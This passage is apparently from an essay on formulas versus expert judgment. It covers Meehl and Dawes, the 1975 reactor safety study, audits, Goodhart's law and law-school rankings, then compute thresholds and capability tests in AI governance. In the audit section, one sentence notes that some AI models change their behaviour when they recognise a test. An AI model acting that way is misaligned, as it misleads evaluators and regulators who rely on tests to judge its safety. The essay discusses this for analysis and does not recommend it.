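The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois. He listed 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were in each prisoner's favour. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes the results for two prison psychiatrists. When they predicted that a parole would succeed, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for Burgess's count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30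 and 51 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the count. The psychiatrists could avoid hard cases by answering "doubtful", while the count gave a prediction for every prisoner.

By 1954 Meehl had found between 16 and 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of a formula, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more so. Grove and Meehl later reported that the exception contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. Meehl was cautious about the result because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, a return to crime or recovery from a psychosis. He also knew little about how skilled the clinicians were, and some researchers had tested a formula on the same people they had used to fit it.

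### The count after 136 studies

Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing formulas with clinicians in a meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). On average, formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent.

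Grove and Meehl had already summarised the same research in 1996. They counted one method as more accurate only if its lead was about as large as the difference between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. The eight studies favouring clinicians had nothing obvious in common, so they gave no evidence of a particular kind of prediction in which clinicians excelled. Clinicians' experience and training made little difference to the results.

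In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and they never had less. This makes the results favoring the formula more convincing. But Grove and Meehl overstate the case when they call the research "almost 100% consistent", since nearly half the studies found little difference between the two methods. They argue that a tie should count for the formula because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference cost at least twelve times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. However, they concede that a commercial computer report on a personality test could cost more than a clinician's time to interpret the same test.

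### Dawes's equal weights

Most of these formulas are linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add the results. Statisticians usually choose the weights that would have best predicted the outcomes of past cases. Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that a formula often works about as well if every fact has the same weight.

Dawes asks how a university should compare an applicant who has an entrance test score of 750 and average grades of 3.3 with another who has 680 and 3.7. The university has to put test scores and grades on a common scale before adding them. Suppose the average applicant has 650 and 3.5, and the standard deviation, which measures how far applicants typically are from the average, is 100 points for the test and 0.2 for grades. The first applicant is one standard deviation above average on the test and one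 below on grades, for a total of 0. The second is 0.3 standard deviations above average on the test and 1 above on grades, for a total of 1.3, and so ranks higher.

Now suppose past records support a weight of 0.6 for the test and 0.4 for grades. The totals become 0.2 and 0.58, and the second applicant still ranks higher. The order changes only if the test has almost three times the weight of grades.

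The same holds for whole groups of applicants. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers go together, and is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. If one formula counts the test twice as heavily as grades and another does the reverse, their results have a correlation of 0.8 even when test scores and grades are unrelated. If test scores and grades have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the two formulas' results rises to 0.93.

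The table gives some of Dawes's results, as correlations between predictions and what actually happened.

| What was predicted | Average human judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

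Fitted weights do worse on new cases when the original sample is small, because they fit chance patterns in the sample as well as real ones. Dawes says they need 15 or 20 cases per variable before they outperform equal weights. The studies of grades had only 90 students for ten variables, while the study of neurosis and psychosis had 861 patients for eleven, and its fitted weights clearly outperformed equal weights. Cook quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's general conclusion that a formula with equal weights is likely to predict new cases about as accurately as one fitted to the original sample.

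None of these predictions was very good. A dean told Dawes that a correlation of 0.4 was little better than the admissions committee's 0.2, because "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the dean was assuming someone could predict the rest, although much of a young person's career depends on chance.

Dawes thought formulas still needed experts to choose the variables and to know whether a high value is a good or a bad sign. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, expert doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients, recorded features of the tissue and rated how severe each case was. Their severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival. The doctors had seen what mattered in the tissue but had combined it badly. The philosophers Bishop and Trout think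 experts should sometimes defer to a formula simple enough for a bright eight-year-old to work out, but they add that finding the formula takes some expertise.

Dawes's best-known formula predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) recounts a test in which 28 of 30 happy couples made love more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Harford advises researchers to ask about happiness before the counting starts. In one later study, researchers asked afterwards and found a correlation of 0.81, about twice that of an earlier study. One participant decided to divorce after seeing her own figures.

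### The clinicians' replies

Clinicians objected that a formula ignores rare facts that settle a case. Meehl himself supplied the standard example, in which a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Tuesday because he nearly always does. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg that morning should overrule the formula.

Clinicians see too many exceptions to the formula. Suppose a formula that predicts success or failure is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a clinician reverses ten of its predictions. If those ten are like the rest, about eight were right and two were wrong, so the total falls to 74. The clinician improves on the formula only if more than half of the reversed predictions were wrong, although only a fifth of all its predictions are. In one of the studies Meehl reviewed, counsellors who saw the formula's prediction before predicting students' grades tended to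 be less accurate than the formula alone. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, so the study is only weak evidence against overruling formulas in general.

Dawes also argues that making exceptions to a statistical rule can be unfair. A committee that admits a low-scoring applicant for some special talent must reject someone with a higher score, who might have had an equal talent that nobody looked for.

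Other critics called the comparisons unfair to clinicians because they averaged good judges with bad ones. Dawes answered with results for individuals. Of 29 clinicians who tried to tell neurosis from psychosis, five did better than equal weights and none did better than fitted weights. In another study, 43 bank loan officers tried to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average they classified 74 per cent correctly, compared with 80 per cent using only the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities. Nine officers did better than the ratio. A bank that wanted to rely on those nine would first have to test them on more firms to find out whether they were skilled or lucky.

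Clinicians also said that statistics about groups do not apply to a unique individual. Grove and Meehl answer that someone forced to play Russian roulette once, with a choice between a revolver holding one bullet and another holding five, would still care about the odds. But they acknowledge a real problem, since every patient belongs to many groups with different odds, and someone has to decide which group to use.

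A formula might also fail in a clinic with different patients. Grove and Meehl knew of no evidence that a change of patients would eliminate a large advantage. They recommended that a clinic record hits and misses for a few hundred cases, which a trainee could do. The record would also show how accurate the clinic's own staff were.

### When intuition deserves trust

Some experts do have remarkable intuition. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who sensed that a building was about to collapse and ordered their crews out before they could say why. Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying the failures of intuition, worked with Klein for several years to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two concluded that they mostly agreed.

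Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's 2009 paper "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that some signs reliably indicate what will happen next, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses who care for premature babies can meet both conditions, because an infected baby shows subtle signs and a test soon shows whether they were right. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts fail the first condition, because the signs they rely on have little stable connection with the outcome. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, since people can feel just as sure in an irregular environment as in a regular one.

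These conditions explain many of the results that Meehl and Grove collected. A parole board may wait years to learn whether a released prisoner commits another crime, and it never learns what the prisoners it kept inside would have done, so it can sit for decades without getting better at predicting. The useful signs in such an environment are weak, and a formula has the advantage of applying them the same way every time.

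Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true.

### Drug trials and significance tests

Doctors who prescribe a drug have a similar problem. They see patients get better, but they cannot see what would have happened to the same patients without the drug. Most patients with a cold, for example, get better anyway. Until 1962 American law required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked. That year, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled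 investigations".

Qualified experts still ran and evaluated these investigations, but a company could no longer rely on testimonials from satisfied doctors. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs, issued rules on what a controlled trial had to include, such as a comparison group and safeguards against bias in assigning patients. The Supreme Court upheld the agency's approach in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973). It said Congress had regarded the beliefs of physicians, "no matter how fervently held", as treacherous.

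Reviewers then had to decide whether a difference between two groups of patients was more than luck, and they usually relied on a significance test. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, explains the test with the intelligence scores of boys and girls. It calculates how often an investigator would find a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference between them. Suppose 60 of 100 patients recover on a drug and 45 of 100 on a dummy pill. If the drug did nothing, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 3 per cent of the time. By convention, a difference is called "significant" when this probability is below 5 per cent.

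For decades the agency generally expected two successful trials. A useless drug has about a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing significantly helpful in one trial, and about one chance in 1,600 in two independent trials. But if a company ran twenty trials of that drug, the chance of at least two successes would be about 9 per cent, so the agency also needs to know about the failed trials. Porter's account of rules fits this arrangement well, because the company that pays for a trial stands to gain from a favourable reading, and a standard fixed in advance leaves it less room to argue for one.

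The 5 per cent threshold is still arbitrary. If 58 patients had recovered on the drug instead of 60, the figure would have been about 7 per cent and the trial would have failed. The test is also a poor measure of how much a drug helps. With 10,000 patients in each group, recovery rates of 51.5 and 50 per cent give the same 3 per cent as the smaller trial, although the benefit is only a tenth as large. Someone has to judge whether the benefit is worth the side effects.

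The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in *Mindless Statistics* (2004), called the usual practice of significance testing a "null ritual". Researchers test the hypothesis of no difference, apply the 5 per cent threshold and claim support for their own theory, often without having said what that theory predicts. Meehl, who had defended formulas against clinicians, was among the harshest critics of this habit. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), he partly blamed excessive reliance on significance tests for the slow progress of fields such as personality and social psychology, where theories tended to fade as people lost interest, without being refuted.

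Meehl's two positions are consistent. A parole formula makes a prediction about each prisoner, and each prediction can be wrong. A psychological theory, by contrast, may predict only that two groups will differ, and with enough people almost any two groups differ somewhat. A false theory then has about an even chance of getting the direction right. Meehl's *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990) lists ten factors that distort such tests, some in favour of the theory and some against it, usually by large and unknown amounts. Randomized drug trials are less open to this criticism because the groups have no systematic difference except the treatment.

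### Predictions without outcomes

All this evidence comes from cases in which someone eventually learned whether the prisoner offended again, the firm went bankrupt or the patient recovered. Dawes also wanted to use formulas where nobody could measure the outcome. A university would like to admit students who will have fulfilling careers, but it cannot define such a career precisely, and would have to wait at least twenty years after graduation to see one. Dawes suggested adding up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation, since students who do better on each are probably more likely to have fulfilling careers.

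The city of Denver used a similar method in the 1970s to choose a bullet for its police. The police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker from firing back, and civil liberties groups feared worse injuries. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers which effects mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on them. The policymakers could not agree on how much weight to give each effect, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. Everyone involved accepted the bullet with the highest score, which the experts' ratings showed to be better at stopping an attacker than the existing bullet and less likely to injure. But the equal weights settled a dispute about values, so no later outcome could show that they were right.

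Harms that have not yet occurred are even harder to predict. Evaluators can check whether an AI model completed the tasks in a capability test, but they have no past catastrophes to compare the scores with. Experts who judge the model's danger from experience, including staff whom a developer surveys, have none either. Dawes's results do not apply here, because his equal weights worked with variables already known to be connected to the outcome. The failure of a formula does not make intuition more reliable, because nobody has received feedback on an event that has never happened.

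Waiting may not show which prediction was better. Suppose a scoring method puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 a year and an experienced engineer puts it at 1 in 100. Ten years without a disaster would be 99 per cent likely if the score was right and 90 per cent likely if the engineer was, so they would provide little evidence for either estimate over the other.

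## Reactor risk estimates and audit scores since 1975

In the early 1970s, American nuclear engineers had too little operating experience to estimate the chance of a meltdown from the record alone. About 50 commercial reactors were running in the United States, with some 200 years of operation between them, and none had melted its fuel. A record that short would probably include no meltdowns whether the chance of one was 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year or twenty times higher.

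A 1957 government study had estimated the worst harm that a large reactor accident could do, but gave little attention to how likely one was. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set out to calculate the probability so that it could advise Congress on the law that compensated the public for reactor accidents. Its safety expert Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Earlier estimates had been wildly inconsistent, and the agency was an exposed institution in Porter's sense because its whole programme was under attack.

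In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation that January, published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took about 60 people three years and cost some $4 million. His team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors they expected by 1980, they put the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million, the same as for a meteor hitting an American town.

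### A fault tree with three failures

The team calculated these figures using event trees and fault trees, which engineers had developed for the Department of Defense and NASA. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a burst pipe, and traces what happens next depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from the failure of a whole system and works back to the smaller failures that could cause it, joining them with "and" and "or".

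Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which can deliver enough water, and a single valve that all the water must pass through. The system fails if both pumps fail or the valve sticks. Each pump fails 1 time in 100, and the valve sticks 1 time in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). Including valve failures, the system fails about 2 times in 10,000.

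An engineer can do this sum for a system that has never failed, but needs a failure rate for each part. Two hundred reactor-years were too few to provide most of these rates, so Rasmussen's team used rates from coal and oil power stations and chemical plants. Specialists then judged how much to raise the rates for parts that would have to work in radiation and hot steam. For most parts, the highest plausible rate was 10 or 100 times the lowest, and for a few it was 1,000 times.

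The engineer also has to decide whether the failures are independent. Suppose that one time in ten, whatever stops pump A also stops pump B, perhaps because the same electrician wired both wrongly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Both pumps would then fail together about 11 times in 10,000 instead of once, and the whole system would fail about six times as often.

Rasmussen's team looked for common causes throughout the study, for instance by checking which parts the same worker would service. At other points they assumed independence, as when they multiplied the probabilities of the radioactive release, the weather and the number of people downwind to find the chance of a given number of deaths. They admitted that a violent storm might cause an accident, but argued that it would also scatter the radioactivity and so reduce the harm.

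### The Lewis review

Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee responsible for nuclear energy, had misgivings about the study, particularly its executive summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, whose members included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study understated the uncertainty. Rasmussen's team had allowed for an error of a factor of five in either direction. The group thought this was too small but could not supply a better figure.

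Its clearest example was a calculation about control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would fail together. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods were independent, all three would fail 1 time in a trillion (10⁻¹²). At the other extreme, the team supposed that in one of every hundred cases where one rod failed, they all did, which gives 1 in a million (10⁻⁶). It then multiplied the two figures and took the square root:

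√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average of the same two figures is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is five hundred times as large. Nothing known about control rods favoured one kind of average over the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

They preferred a later estimate based on an actual failure. During a test of an American-designed reactor in Germany, operators had found the emergency shutdown system out of order. One such failure in 659 reactor-years is a rate of about 1.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. If monthly tests leave a fault undiscovered for two weeks on average, the system will be out of order about 6 times in every 100,000 times a reactor needs it. That was four to five times the figure in WASH-1400. An estimate based on one failure is very uncertain too, but readers can see where it came from.

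The reviewers accepted the use of expert judgment, noting that betting odds on racehorses are also opinions and match the results remarkably well over time. Bettors have an advantage over the engineers, though, because they learn the result within minutes. The group recognised a version of this problem and advised extra caution where nobody had experience, as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. It also complained that readers of WASH-1400 often could not tell a measured rate from an opinion or a simplified model.

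Some errors in the study exaggerated the danger. Rasmussen's team had no way to quantify operators' ability to improvise. In 1975, for example, operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama improvised a way to keep the core cool after a fire burned through cables that served the safety systems. Other errors made the reactors look safer than they were. The team had examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 more, many of which lacked an automatic safeguard that made one kind of meltdown ten times less likely. The group saw no way to weigh these errors against each other. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was far below the limit set by experience.

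Lewis and colleagues still thought that fault trees were sound and that the NRC should use them more. They were harsher about the executive summary, the only part that most politicians and journalists read. Its charts compared reactors with fires and hurricanes by counting only people who would die soon after an accident. Yet the study's figures for a one-in-a-million accident included 170 cancers a year, mostly over the following few decades. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe.

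The NRC replied on 18 January 1979, in a statement that its chairman sent to Congress. It withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Staff could keep using the study to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but not as the "principal basis" for any regulatory decision. The NRC would also attach the Lewis report to every copy of the study it sent out.

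The statement supported wider use of the method, but the staff did not take it as encouragement. Thomas Murley, later a senior NRC official, recalled a "chilling effect", and *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a post on the NRC's history blog, describes the method as dead for two months.

### Three Mile Island and the method's recovery

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained away. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and human error as major sources of risk when regulators worried more about the rupture of a large pipe. Six months before the accident, the Lewis group had complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities to reflect these findings.

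The Three Mile Island accident supported the study's ranking of dangers much better than its estimate of the overall chance of a meltdown. If American reactors had run for about 400 years in all by then, the study's rate implied a 2 per cent chance of a meltdown by that date, and the upper end of its range, 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year, implied about 10 per cent. One accident cannot refute either rate. The study also predicted that the most likely core melt would kill nobody outside the plant, and at Three Mile Island the containment building held back nearly all the radioactivity.

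In 1988 the NRC asked every operator to search its own plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most did so with fault trees. Two years later it published NUREG-1150, a new study of five plants. Where data were lacking, for example on whether a melting core would burst the containment, the analysts asked panels of experts. Each expert gave a range of probabilities and the reasons for it. The analysts weighted the answers equally and published them, so that readers could see how far the experts disagreed. The NRC expected the study to influence its policy on severe accidents, so it had formed a special committee in June 1989 to review the draft.

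Since the 1990s the NRC has called its approach "risk-informed", to distinguish it from basing decisions on risk estimates alone. Under guidance from 1998, an operator that wants to test a pump every three months instead of every month must show that the change leaves several independent layers of protection and adequate safety margins. It must also calculate how much more likely core damage becomes, and monitor the results of the change. The NRC regards an increase of less than 1 in a million a year as very small, and would not normally consider one above 1 in 100,000. The calculated increase can therefore be grounds for rejecting a change, but is not enough on its own to justify one, whereas the Corps of Engineers had claimed that its benefit-cost ratio settled the matter.

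Regulators also use the trees to judge how serious an event was. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group long critical of the industry, gives the example of an emergency pump found to have been broken for some time. In the tree above, losing pump A raises the chance that cooling will fail from 2 in 10,000 to 101 in 10,000, or about fifty times. If the pumps share causes of failure, as in the second version of the tree, the chance rises only about nine times. Either increase would be reason for the operator to repair the pump quickly.

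### Whether it worked better

The best evidence for the method is the weaknesses it found. In one of the two reactors it studied, Rasmussen's team traced the largest share of the meltdown risk to a problem with check valves, which are supposed to stop water flowing backwards. By 1978 the reactors with this weakness had a remedy, even though nobody could vouch for the estimate of total risk.

There is much less evidence that anyone can calculate the total. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that WASH-1400 had most likely overestimated the probability of a meltdown by a factor of 12, and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Science Applications, the company that wrote the comparison, had helped to calculate the original fault trees, so its view that reactors were safer than WASH-1400 claimed deserves some suspicion. But its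 finding about the error bars agrees with the Lewis group and went against its own earlier work.

American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt. The chance of such a record is about 80 per cent if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 a year and 32 per cent if it is 1 in 4,000, so the record still does not settle which rate is closer to the truth. Unplanned shutdowns also became much rarer after 1979, but plants improved operator training and control-room layouts in the same years, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from fault trees. Abroad, the tsunami at Fukushima in 2011 flooded backup generators at several reactors at once, and three cores melted. Multiplying small failure probabilities together is misleading when a common cause like this can produce several failures at once.

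Regulators could still misuse a risk estimate when they treated it as only one input to a decision. In late 2001, NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks at the top of the reactor vessel. The owner asked for more time, and the staff, relying partly on a risk estimate, let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The estimate had accounted for cracks but not for a hole in the steel.

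### Power and the audit of paperwork

Estimating a pump's failure rate does not change how often it fails, but a hospital or university that knows how inspectors will score it can change what it does. Sociologists use the term reactivity for changes in people or organisations that result from being measured. Some AI models also change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), studied one form of it in *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society* (1997). He observed that auditors, who had once mainly checked company accounts, now also checked hospitals, schools and environmental programmes. According to LSE's *Reforming auditing risk management governance*, he believed this happened because governments had moved from running services directly to supervising them through regulators and each organisation's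 own controls.

Auditors cannot be experts in every field they audit, from surgery to teaching to sewage. Power argued that they therefore tend to check whether an organisation has a system for controlling its work, more than the work itself, and he called this the "control of control". Suppose a meat plant has to keep its cold store below 5 degrees. An inspector could measure the temperature. An auditor of the control system checks whether the plant has a written procedure, whether a worker signs the temperature log every hour, and whether a manager reviews it. The auditor would pass a worker who fills in the whole log at the end of the shift, but fail one who watches the store closely and forgets to sign.

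Power described two ways such audits go wrong. An organisation may set up an office to produce the paperwork and leave everybody else to work as before, so that the audit has no effect. Or the audit may distort the work itself. *In checking, we trust*, a review of his book in Times Higher Education, gives the example of the British government's grading of university research. The grades encouraged academics, including some better suited to teaching, to teach less and write more, and universities bid against one another for prolific researchers.

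Auditors still have good reason to check systems. An auditor who visits once a year and takes one thermometer reading learns little about the other 364 days, whereas the log covers all of them, if it is kept honestly. A sensible audit compares the log with a few surprise readings. Proposals to audit AI developers raise the same choice between checking systems and measuring directly. Some scholars also think Power's thesis has been accepted more widely than its evidence justifies. *There is no such thing as an audit society* acknowledges the thesis's extraordinary success and attributes it partly to how much Power has written on the subject.

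### Goodhart's law and the law schools

In 1975, the year of Rasmussen's final report, the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, noticed a related problem in monetary policy. Economists had found a stable relation between the quantity of money and the rest of the economy. When governments tried to steer the economy by controlling that quantity, banks and borrowers turned to kinds of credit that the official measure did not cover, and the relation broke down. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put the idea more generally in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

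This claim is too general to be a law. A measure can stay useful as a target if the easiest way to raise it is to do the thing it measures. A high jumper, for example, can improve her recorded height only by jumping higher. Problems start when people can raise a measure more easily in some other way.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed 137 administrators and teachers at American law schools. According to ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*, they found that most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their place in the yearly *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, and that many were spending heavily in "a kind of arms race". Their later book, *Engines of Anxiety*, also drew on several other sources, and AAUP's *How Law School Rankings Change Legal Education* calls the picture it presents "fairly grim".

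The ranking was based partly on the median entrance test score of a school's students. For years the magazine counted only full-time students, and some schools moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes. In a class of 201, the median is the 101st score from the top. If the school moves the 40 lowest scorers to a part-time programme, the median becomes the 81st score, so the figure rises although the school teaches the same people.

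Another component was the share of graduates with jobs. If 160 of a school's 200 graduates have found work, the school can raise its rate from 80 to 90 per cent by hiring 20 of the others in its own library for a few months. The magazine and the American Bar Association eventually tightened the rules so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as a job in a law firm. In GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), a report on the book, Sauder doubts that the tighter rules frightened anyone, saying, "It's a continual game."

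Rankings also changed the schools they ranked. A school might drop from 48th to 52nd place because of small, random differences in the data. If some strong applicants then choose a rival, the school's median test score falls, and it deserves its lower rank the following year. Admissions data from 1996 to 2003 show that rank influenced where students applied and whom schools admitted. This evidence does not depend on the opinions of administrators, who have a reason to blame the rankings in interviews if they dislike them.

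### What audits and rankings brought to light

Defenders of audits and rankings reply that organisations also behaved badly when nobody measured them. Before outsiders asked for comparable figures, a law school could boast in a brochure of its graduates' success and choose what counted as a job. Applicants who were about to borrow heavily had no easy way to check these claims. The tighter rules on job placement did not end the manipulation, but they gave applicants a more useful number.

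Medicine provides stronger examples. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, the anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin began counting the children who died after heart surgery. Senior colleagues resisted his findings, and the operations continued. A public inquiry concluded in 2001 that between 30 and 35 more infants had died there from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. The surgeons' long training and the respect of their profession had not protected the patients.

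Evidence from Stafford Hospital, also in England, supports both sides. A comparison published in 2007 put deaths at the trust that ran the hospital 27 per cent above the expected number. Managers blamed the way clerks had recorded diagnoses, which can distort such a figure. Investigators from the national health regulator visited the hospital and found an emergency department so short of nurses that receptionists were deciding which patients were urgent. They also found staff under pressure to meet a national target for getting patients out of the emergency department within four hours.

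## Why AI governance turned to numeric capability tests from 2023

The death figure for Stafford Hospital gave outsiders a reason to visit, though it did not prove that the hospital's care was bad. In early 2023 people outside the AI companies had little comparable evidence about AI models. A company and its critics could disagree publicly about whether a new model was safe without agreeing on what would count as evidence. Over the next three years companies and governments tied safety requirements to two kinds of number, the amount of computation that went into a model and its scores on capability tests.

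### From voluntary policies to legal duties

In September 2023 a non-profit in Berkeley, then called ARC Evals and now METR, proposed that AI developers write safety rules for themselves. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked each developer to state in advance which dangerous abilities its protections could not handle, how it would test for them, and what it would do if they appeared. One example was the ability to guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. A developer that could not stop users from getting this help would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff.

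The AI company Anthropic published its own policy the same month. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level. Anthropic defined the nearer levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Policies that link capability thresholds to safeguards are now often called frontier safety frameworks.

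Governments first used the amount of computation in training to decide which models needed oversight. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

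At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks with capability thresholds and matching safeguards. Up to 20 companies signed, according to *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), a talk by METR's policy director. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act later required companies to publish frameworks. In Europe, companies can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. Most large developers signed it, but Meta did not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models.

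### The compute threshold

Of all these requirements, the compute threshold comes closest to mechanical objectivity in Porter's sense, because officials can apply it without looking at the model. For a language model, a common approximation multiplies the number of parameters, which are the values the model learns in training, by the number of word fragments in its training text, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion fragments needs

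6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is just above the European threshold and far below the former American one. Anyone with the same two figures will get the same answer, as with the bank clerk's 14 points.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why a threshold on training compute suits a regulator. Training compute takes little work to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training. Outsiders can check it too. The Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed, so 10²⁵ operations would keep 5,300 of them busy for ten weeks. A cloud company that rented out the processors could confirm this without seeing the model or its data. The threshold also spares small firms, which cannot afford so much computation.

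Even this rule requires some decisions, such as whether to count the further training that developers usually do after the main run. A recital in the AI Act includes it. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, because it usually adds only about 1 per cent and developers repeat it many times. A model that used 9.95 × 10²⁴ operations in the main run and 1 per cent more afterwards would be below the threshold by their method but above it by the Act's.

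The level of the threshold is also negotiable. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, France and Germany pushed to raise it to reduce the burden on their own firms, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation used in training has quadrupled every year, which is tenfold in about 20 months. In April 2026 the threshold was still at the level legislators set in 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

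The main weakness of the compute threshold is that it does not measure what the finished model can do. A huge model might be good mainly at translation, while a much smaller one trained on the right data could help someone make a pathogen. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who goes further and describes the relationship between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

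The threshold also does not count computation used after training. Suppose a model breaks into a certain computer system in 10 per cent of its attempts. In 20 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, with the same training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the American order, the AI Act and the British government's emerging code, and found that none of them covers computation used after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this extra computation could make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it, but adds that many of the techniques stop helping after a point.

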